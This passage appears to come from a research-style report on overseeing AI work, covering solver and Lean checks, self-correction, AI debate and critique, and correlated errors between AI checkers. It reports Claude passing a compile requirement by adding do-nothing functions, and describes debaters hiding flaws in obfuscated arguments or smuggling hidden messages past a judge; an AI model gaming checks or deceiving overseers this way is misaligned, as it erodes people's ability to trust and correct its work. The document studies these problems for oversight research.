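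A program of this kind always gives the same verdict on the same input, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. But it can only check the work against a specification, a precise statement of what the work has to satisfy, and the person who writes the specification may get it wrong.

### Consistency checks and certificates

The simplest procedures are consistency checks. *Automation and Validation*, a short essay on checking AI output, describes them as necessary but not sufficient. In a structural calculation, for example, the forces at the supports must add up to the load. A calculation that fails this check is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong for another reason.

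A certificate is more powerful. It is information supplied with an answer that makes the answer far easier to confirm than it was to find. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime.

Structural engineering has certificates too. By a standard theorem, a steel frame that bends a long way before it breaks can carry a load if some set of internal forces balances the load and nowhere exceeds the strength of the steel. Finding such a set may take a long search, but to check one, a program only has to confirm that the forces balance and compare the forces in each member with its strength. The theorem assumes that the frame does not buckle first, so someone has to check that separately.

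The program that checks a certificate can be short and simple, even if a very capable model found the answer. This makes certificates attractive for scalable oversight.

### Can a model do without outside feedback?

An early reason to want external verifiers was that models were bad at correcting their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the model from reviewing work that was already right, its accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could correct some of its errors, but it could not reliably tell which answers were wrong.

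As a general claim, the title is now out of date. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on reasoning tasks and word games, and found that self-correction improved the average result on every benchmark. It helped most on satisfiability problems, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that meets a long list of conditions. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only means going through the list. Models seem to correct themselves best on problems like these, which include a way to check the answer. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on satisfiability problems, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On the other reasoning benchmarks, the rate of right answers turned wrong reached 13.25% for one model.

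Strong models have less to gain from review. Suppose a model starts with accuracy *A*, and a review repairs a fraction *R* of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction *H* of its right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows that accuracy then changes by (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*. If a review repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% gains 14.2 percentage points. A model that starts at 95% loses 0.85 points from the same review, because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil.

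Zhang also measured the effect on 29 freely downloadable models. A second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. These models are weaker than the best commercial ones, which may already correct many of their mistakes while working out their first answer.

A good verifier brings *H* close to zero, because the model leaves alone any work that passes. It also gives the model new information about the work that fails. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) describes a benchmark in which voting and self-correction held back doubtful records without correcting them, while fixed checks did better than paid models.

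### A structural solver in the loop

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework…*, applied this idea to beams, trusses and frames. Their system works as follows:

1. The user describes a structure in ordinary language, and a model turns the description into a design with dimensions, materials and loads.
2. A finite-element solver, which treats the structure as many small connected pieces, calculates its stresses and deflections.
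3. A code checker compares the results with limits based on Chinese design standards. A simply supported beam, for example, may sag by no more than 1/250 of its span. The checker lists every violation, with the actual value, the limit and the size of the excess.
4. The model receives the list with an instruction about which way to go. If a beam sags 21% too much, the instruction might be to deepen the section or use a stronger grade of material. The model revises the design, and the system returns to step 2.

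The loop stops when no violations remain or after ten rounds. If the design passes but scores poorly on measures such as safety or economy, the model proposes three variants, and the solver analyses each.

Luo and colleagues ran 44 cases ten times each, with and without the loops:

| Structure | Cases | Met the code without the loops | Met the code with the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
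| Cantilever beam | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

Adding more models did not help by itself. A single prompt, one agent with all the tools, and a team of five agents without the loops each scored 56.8%. Access to a solver made no difference until the system turned the solver's results into changes that the model had to make. In a small test on five of the cases, Luo and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every design still met the code.

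About six of the 440 runs with the loops failed, all of them involving frames. The layout was at fault in these cases, and the loop could resize members but not rearrange them. The system marked the designs as failed and left the decision to the engineer.

The same code checker guided the repairs and graded the results, so the 98.6% shows that the model could nearly always satisfy that checker, not how many of the designs a structural engineer would approve. Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work. The starting figure of 56.8% also depends on the mix of cases, and would have been lower with a larger share of trusses and frames.

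### Why a person still confirms the supports

A solver's result is only as reliable as the solver and its input, so Luo and colleagues verify the process in three layers.

The first layer tests the solver itself on ten standard problems. Its answers for simple beams must be within 1% of the results from textbook formulas. For continuous beams, trusses and frames, they must be within 2% or 3% of reference results, mostly from separate models in ANSYS, a commercial analysis program. The solver must pass these tests again after any change.

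The second layer tests whether the model has described the right structure. A program checks that the structure has connection points, at least one support and a load. The system then draws the structure and shows the user its type, dimensions, supports and loads. It starts the calculation only after the user confirms them.

The third layer is the code check. For some violations, it also looks up the relevant clause so that an engineer can trace the verdict.

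The second layer needs a person because a description can be complete but wrong. A model might confuse the span of one bay with the total length of the beam, or apply a load in the wrong direction. The solver would then correctly analyse the wrong structure, and the code checker might pass it. A program can confirm that a beam has supports, but it can't determine from the design alone whether they match those on site.

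Luo and colleagues scripted the user's confirmations to make the runs repeatable, so their experiments did not measure how often a real user would notice a wrong support in the preview.

### Letting tested tools do the calculating

The same division of work can apply to formulas. Yared Bekele, a researcher at the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, has built a system for geotechnical engineering, which deals with soil and foundations. In *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?*, Bekele (2026) says that for a calculation to be trustworthy, an engineer must be able to trace each formula to a published source, get the same result when repeating the calculation later, and defend the choice of method.

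Models can fail the first requirement without anyone noticing. Bekele (2026), in *GeoMCP*, gives the example of an engineer who asks a model to use Meyerhof's method to calculate how much load the soil under a foundation can bear. The model writes code that uses an expression from Terzaghi's method for one factor. The answer looks plausible, and nothing signals that the method has changed.

In Bekele's system, each method has a "method card", a readable file that lists its equations, units, assumptions, limits and published source. The model chooses a card and supplies the inputs, and a separate program then evaluates the equations and checks that the units are consistent. An engineer can compare the card with the published source once, and after that the program uses the same formula every time.

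Bekele tested the system on an official worked example for Eurocode 7, the European standard for geotechnical design, and its results closely matched the reference values. This shows that the program calculated one kind of foundation correctly, but it is weaker evidence about the model's part of the work, which is choosing the method and reading the site data. The unit check would catch a pressure entered as a length, but it would miss a soil strength copied from the wrong borehole, because the units would still be correct.

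### Machine-checked mathematics

The case for this view is strongest in mathematics, where a fixed procedure can check a whole argument. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. In *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. Since the kernel checks every step, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician or a model that often makes mistakes.

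Until recently, writing such proofs took too long for most purposes. Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than any referee could read.

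In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model and withdrew three of them within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had come with Lean code. Lean would have rejected a formal proof with the wrong sign in one of its steps. The incident is weak statistical evidence for formal checking, however, because more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error was likely to fall among them anyway.

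### Can the proof checker be wrong?

The kernel is also a program, and it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately, because that version had a different bug that happened to let the proof through.

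De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues produced a fix within an hour of the bug report. Opinions differed on what the incident meant for independent checkers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a sceptical post from that week, noted that there was no known case of such a checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Soon afterwards, an AI system at OpenAI found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

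Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche's checking method is consistent, assuming the set theory behind the proof is consistent. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

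The kernel has a much better record than any model acting as a checker. When someone finds a bug in it, a single fix protects every later proof, and people can recheck earlier proofs. A model's blind spot is harder to locate, and the next version may have a different one.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Even a perfect kernel would show only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore begins its advice on judging such proofs with the question of whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

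It gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone trying to prove it would fail and might notice the slip. A slip that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

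Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code verified the proof of the conjecture.

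In other cases, just reading the statement takes a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Xena Project knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

A small audit suggests that overstated claims are a more common problem than faulty kernels. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on 26 Lean files that support the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

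Lean also doesn't check the written explanation that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked ChatGPT to write the same argument in Lean. It corrected the factors without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

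They found a similar gap in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An estimate in the written paper is stronger than the corresponding one in the Lean code. This doesn't affect the theorem that Lean checked, but anyone who uses the stronger estimate in other work relies on a result that Lean has not verified. An engineer could make the same mistake by assuming that, because a design passed a solver, the attached calculation report must also be right.

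### When the specification doesn't fit the world

A verifier tests work against a specification but cannot establish whether the specification fits the world. In mathematics, a careful reader can often check the fit by studying the definitions, while in engineering someone may have to visit the site.

*Automation and Validation* describes formally verified collision-avoidance software for aircraft. The guarantee covered only objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and real aircraft do neither. In the earlier example of the 8 m beam, a solver confirms both answers because each is correct for the supports used to calculate it.

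A verifier can also omit a necessary check. A program that checks a floor for strength and sagging, but not vibration, will pass a floor that shakes when people walk across it. A model that revises its work until a verifier accepts it may end up exploiting such gaps. During the Bun port, Claude met the requirement that everything compile by adding functions that did nothing.

When a system trims a design closer to the specified limits, safety depends more on the specification being right, because spare strength can protect people from a load that nobody entered. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the loops reduced the material used by about 5.8%, and the average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Saving material is a benefit, and the remaining margin is still generous.

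Supporters of this view can reply that a specification is usually much shorter than the work it describes, so people should spend their time checking the specification. UK bridge engineers already do something similar when they agree the design criteria before detailed design begins. This approach works well for a beam with two supports and one load, but it is harder for a hospital with thousands of structural members and many load combinations. There, a wrong support in the preview may be as easy to miss as a mistake in the calculations.

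Many expert questions also have no complete specification. A program can confirm that a legal case exists and that a lawyer has quoted it accurately, but it can't determine whether a court should find the argument convincing. A structural solver can compare the strength of two repair schemes for an old wall, but the choice between them may depend on how much disruption the owner will accept or how far the engineer trusts a survey of the wall's condition.

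## The view that AI debate and critique can help a weaker judge

When no program can settle a question, a person has to judge the answer, and may know much less about the subject than the AI that produced it. Some AI safety researchers think other AI systems can close part of this gap by pointing out flaws in the answer or arguing against it. The person still decides, but only has to understand the point in dispute.

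Researchers designed most of these methods for training, where a judge's mistakes can do lasting harm. If a person accepts wrong work, the model learns to produce more of it.

### Critique

In the simplest version, a model writes a critique listing the flaws in a piece of work, and a person decides whether each flaw is real. An engineer looking for a mistake in 40 pages of calculations may have to read all of them. If a critique lists the load factor on page 31 as wrong, the engineer can turn to that page and look up the factor.

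In early work at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* recounts. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code and found that it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

An engineer who believes an invented flaw may reject correct work. The less the judge knows, the harder it is to tell an invented flaw from a real one, and with critique alone, no one disputes the critic's claims.

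### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting models answer each other's criticisms until the judge knows enough to decide. In their game, two models, usually called Alice and Bob, compete for the judge's approval:

1. Alice and Bob see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
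4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either point, but can understand both.

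A debate like this follows one line of argument and leaves out most of what someone could say about Alaska or Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses. The judge can ignore the other lines of argument because a skilled opponent would have chosen the most damaging one.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a false answer has to make statements that are consistent with each other and with everything the judge can check, while the opponent only has to expose one inconsistency. If the claim is true, each debater does best by telling the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

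### Narrowing an argument to one step

Debate can also let a judge settle questions that would take far too long to work through in full. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all.

Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures must add up to her incorrect total of 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat this until only one number is left, after about 20 rounds. The judge tests whether it is prime and finds that Alice's claim about it is false.

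If Alice had started with the correct total, every later figure could have been correct too, and Bob would have had nothing to expose.

The same method works for a long calculation. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they keep halving the disputed part until only a single step is left. The method works less well for simulations with random events, because Alice could choose events that are each plausible but almost never happen together.

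### What debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to estimate how much debate could add to a judge's abilities. They replaced the human judge with a program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

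- **With no help**, the judge can answer a question *q* only by computing *H*(*q*). Problems of this kind form the class P.
- **With one model's help**, the judge can check a proposed solution *x*. The answer is yes if there is some *x* that *H* accepts. This gives the class NP, which includes many problems whose solutions seem much easier to check than to find.
- **With two opposing models**, Alice proposes *x* and Bob replies with *y*. Alice wins if there is some *x* that *H* accepts whatever *y* Bob chooses.
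- **With more rounds**, each side gets more moves and replies. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the class PSPACE.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which side would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. An amateur can't calculate this, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

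The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies a precise rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The result gives a reason to hope that judges can supervise work beyond their own ability, but it does not show that people are good enough judges for this to work.

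### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate the judge needs to inspect. It defines "debate query complexity" as the fewest bits, or single yes-or-no values, that the judge can read and still be sure of deciding correctly.

In their method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one step that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, then the two inputs and the output of that step. In a computation with a million steps, naming a step takes 20 bits and checking it takes three more, so the judge reads 23 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit.

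The judge cannot do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read about 20 bits even with the best possible method.

These figures count bits and don't measure how long it takes to find an answer. The question "Is this crack serious?" has a one-bit answer, but an engineer might need a day on site to work it out. The proofs also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake.

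### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

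They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be very hard to factor. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, and divides the claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. Bob knows from the test that Alice is wrong, but cannot tell which part to challenge. Each time Bob chooses a part, Alice can divide it again. The debate will almost certainly end on a small range that contains no factor, so Alice will appear to have been right.

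Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge might notice that Alice's argument depends on a much harder problem than Bob's. But in the physics debates, they could not find a reliable way to distinguish the dishonest arguments from honest ones. A dishonest debater can make such an argument fairly easily by picking a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true, arguing from it to the desired answer, and repeating the process to defend that claim.

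An honest opponent can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Random checks help little. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten steps at random will miss it 99% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is trustworthy only when an argument is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. This excludes some expert knowledge. After years of practice, an engineer may be right that a frame is too light, but be unable to break that judgment into steps that a layperson could check.

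### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by having Alice write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to a faulty step, which the judge then checks. In the basic version, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with an unlimited amount.

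They also allow for questions on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study because its method is flawed, and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three-quarters. The guarantee is useful only if small shifts in such judgments cannot add up to a large change in the final answer. The method needs more human judgments when the answer is more sensitive to these shifts.

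The method also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and that Alice can write the argument out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing it out may be impossible, because even if an argument that another AI could check is short, the version that a person could check may be too long for any AI to produce.

Structural calculations are a fairly good fit, because engineers already write them out for someone else to check. A model could read every page and send the engineer only the steps it disputes. This would save the engineer time, but the engineer would not hear about any error the model missed.

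### Making the critic estimate probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice again splits a claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then choose one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim, and a person judges the last one.

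Suppose Alice's argument has four parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and bets that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 points when the part is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. Since three of the four parts are true, her bets average out to zero. Hiding the error no longer helps Alice because she cannot find it either.

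The drawback is that Bob can use the same doubts against a correct argument. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion would not change much if the probabilities of its parts changed slightly. For example, Alice could use many separate tests to support a claim that some code works, so that doubts about one test matter little.

Alice can win whatever Bob does if she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every smaller question in it. If her answer is false, an honest Bob can win on average, even when the argument is obfuscated. The method rejects true claims that have no stable argument, so it wrongly rejects some claims to avoid accepting false ones.

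Bob may need far more computing power than Alice, though. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few parts.

The main theorem in the first version was also wrong, because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

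### How many judgments are needed?

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler method for the same kinds of problems and showed how the resources it needs depend on the argument's fragility.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published studies support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If most of the 99 don't support it, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly listed. Bob then has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one study at random, and ten checks would find one about 95% of the time. But if Alice lists only 50 studies, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check them all. Under this method's rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too fragile in this way.

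Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number, *ρ*. It is 4 when two-thirds of the studies support the conclusion. If an argument fails whenever any of its steps is wrong, *ρ* equals the number of steps. When Alice repeatedly divides a claim into smaller parts, through *d* levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in *ρᵈ* chance of exposing a false answer. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 200 runs would expose the false answer at least 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining 99³, or 970,299, claims.

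They also prove that no method can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for it. Their count includes judgments that Bob predicts without asking anyone, so a person might have to make far fewer of them.

Many engineering arguments are fragile. A frame with 300 members may be unsafe if just one is too weak, so Bob has to check all 300. A model may be able to do this with little compute when the calculation is written out in full. Checking a random sample would be a poor substitute because it could miss the weak member.

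Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether there should be a second debater. They object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. In their alternative, a single model must prove its claim by answering spot checks. One version works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments were wrong. If the result could survive errors in 1% of them, the check needs roughly hundreds of judgments, however long the computation is. Another version requires the information the model consults to have a special mathematical structure.

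Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation. When the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check every one. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of these proofs treat human judgments as the standard of correctness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead allows for a person who sometimes makes mistakes when checking.

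Dividing a review into small checks can make each one easier, but it also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose a true claim must pass 20 checks, and a person carries out each one correctly 95% of the time. The claim is then guaranteed only a 36% chance of passing them all. Requiring fewer checks would raise that chance but also make it easier for a false claim to pass.

Small steps in an argument can also be hard to judge in isolation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Judgments of individual steps varied widely, and combining them did not produce a reliable verdict.

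Irving and colleagues raise similar concerns about their own proposal. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. The judge might be able to check the logic without understanding the terms, but Irving and colleagues are not sure that people can do this reliably. People also tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing people who are good at judging, and training them.

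### True evidence that misleads

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can leave the judge with a wrong impression. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true claims. It can therefore pursue some other aim through which claims it presents, how it frames them and how it orders them.

Suppose an engineer asks whether a scheme for repairing a wall is safe, and it is. The winning debater might accurately cite the scheme's record, but also tell true stories about delays on projects that used a rival scheme. The engineer would correctly conclude that the first scheme is safe, but might also form an unfairly low opinion of the rival scheme.

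Holland and colleagues study a narrower version of the problem mathematically. In the doubly-efficient debate described above, the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probability estimates, so Alice can shift each estimate slightly without losing and use the shifts to convey information about something outside the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This shows that a debate can carry a hidden message, but not how often people would be misled. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more to check.

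Barnes and Christiano had already seen a related tactic in their experiments, in which a debater made only true claims that together implied something false. They responded by letting the debaters argue about which answer the claims supported. This could keep the tactic from misleading the judge about the answer, but it gives neither debater much reason to correct a false impression about anything else.

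### Debating the beam

In a debate over the 8 m beam, Model A would defend 80 kNm and Model B would defend 53.3 kNm. The dispute would soon narrow to whether the ends of the beam can rotate.

More argument would not settle the question about the connection. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Their rules let debaters show the judge small parts of a large document, provided the debaters cannot falsify them. Here, Model B could point to the connection detail on a drawing, and the judge would need to see the drawing itself rather than Model B's description of it. If the building already exists and the drawing may be out of date, someone has to inspect the connection.

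If nobody has designed the connection yet, neither answer should win. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified.

The debate may never address the supports if both models assume the ends are fixed. Either model could win by pointing out that the description does not specify the supports, but only if it detects the omission. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model to keep the debaters evenly matched, but two copies are more likely to overlook the same assumption.

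When the question does come up, debate means the engineer only has to check a connection detail, but the choice between the two answers depends entirely on that check. Debate and critique can reduce how much trusted judgment a decision needs, but someone still has to provide that judgment.

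## Whether two AI systems make the same mistakes

The value of a second AI checker depends on how often the two checkers agree when both are wrong. This depends on how many errors each checker misses and how much those missed errors overlap.

### Calculating false agreement

Gorbett and colleagues derive the rate of false agreement from basic statistics. The calculation covers only wrong work, since false agreement can't occur on correct work. The first checker accepts a share *p*₁ of the wrong work, and the second accepts a share *p*₂.

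For each wrong item, let *E*₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, and define *E*₂ the same way for the second checker. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are *p*₁ and *p*₂. Their product is 1 only when both checkers accept the item, so the average of the product *E*₁*E*₂ is the false-agreement rate, FA.

The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − *p*₁*p*₂. The error correlation, *ρ*, is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

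FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The term *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap that would occur if the checkers missed errors independently. The rest is the extra overlap that comes from their tendency to miss the same errors. FA can never exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, because the checkers cannot both accept an error that the better one catches.

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of wrong calculations and a better one accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 wrong calculations, the better checker misses 50. The weaker one exposes some of these by rejecting them:

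| Error correlation | Wrong calculations both accept | Errors of the better checker that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 of 50 |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 25 of 50 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | none |

In this example, even a correlation of 0.3 makes false agreement five times as common as it would be with unrelated errors. The correlation can't reach 1 because one checker makes twice as many errors as the other, and the extra errors have no match.

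Agreement is still useful at a correlation of 0.3, since the pair lets through half as many errors as the better checker alone. The reliability of the work they accept also depends on how much of the incoming work is wrong. If 10% of calculations are wrong and both checkers accept all the right ones, about 0.3% of what they both accept is wrong. If half the calculations are wrong, the figure is about 2.4%.

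### Arriving at the same wrong answer

The formula applies when each checker accepts or rejects the same piece of work. If two models instead solve a problem separately and someone compares their answers, both can be wrong, but they falsely agree only if they give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used existing results for 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and for 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

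Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, being from the same company raised the rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy. On Hugging Face, it raised the rate by about 7 points, and sharing a basic architecture added nearly 8 more.

Models from different companies can also be very similar. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

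Multiple-choice questions make this kind of agreement more likely, because there are few wrong answers and one may be especially plausible. In an open calculation, two models that each misplace a digit will almost never get the same number, but two that assume the 8 m beam has fixed ends will both get 53.3 kNm. Matching numbers are therefore good evidence against random slips but much weaker evidence against a shared assumption.

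### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that as models become more accurate, their remaining errors become more alike. When this happens, a second model adds less than its own accuracy suggests.

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so a high rate of agreement is little evidence by itself that they make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues developed a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement that would be expected given the models' accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and factors in the probability each model assigns to each option. A score of 0 means the two models agree no more than expected given their accuracy. CAPA scores rose as models became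 more capable.

Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects checking. Nine models judged answers from 39 models to questions on a difficult multi-subject test, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

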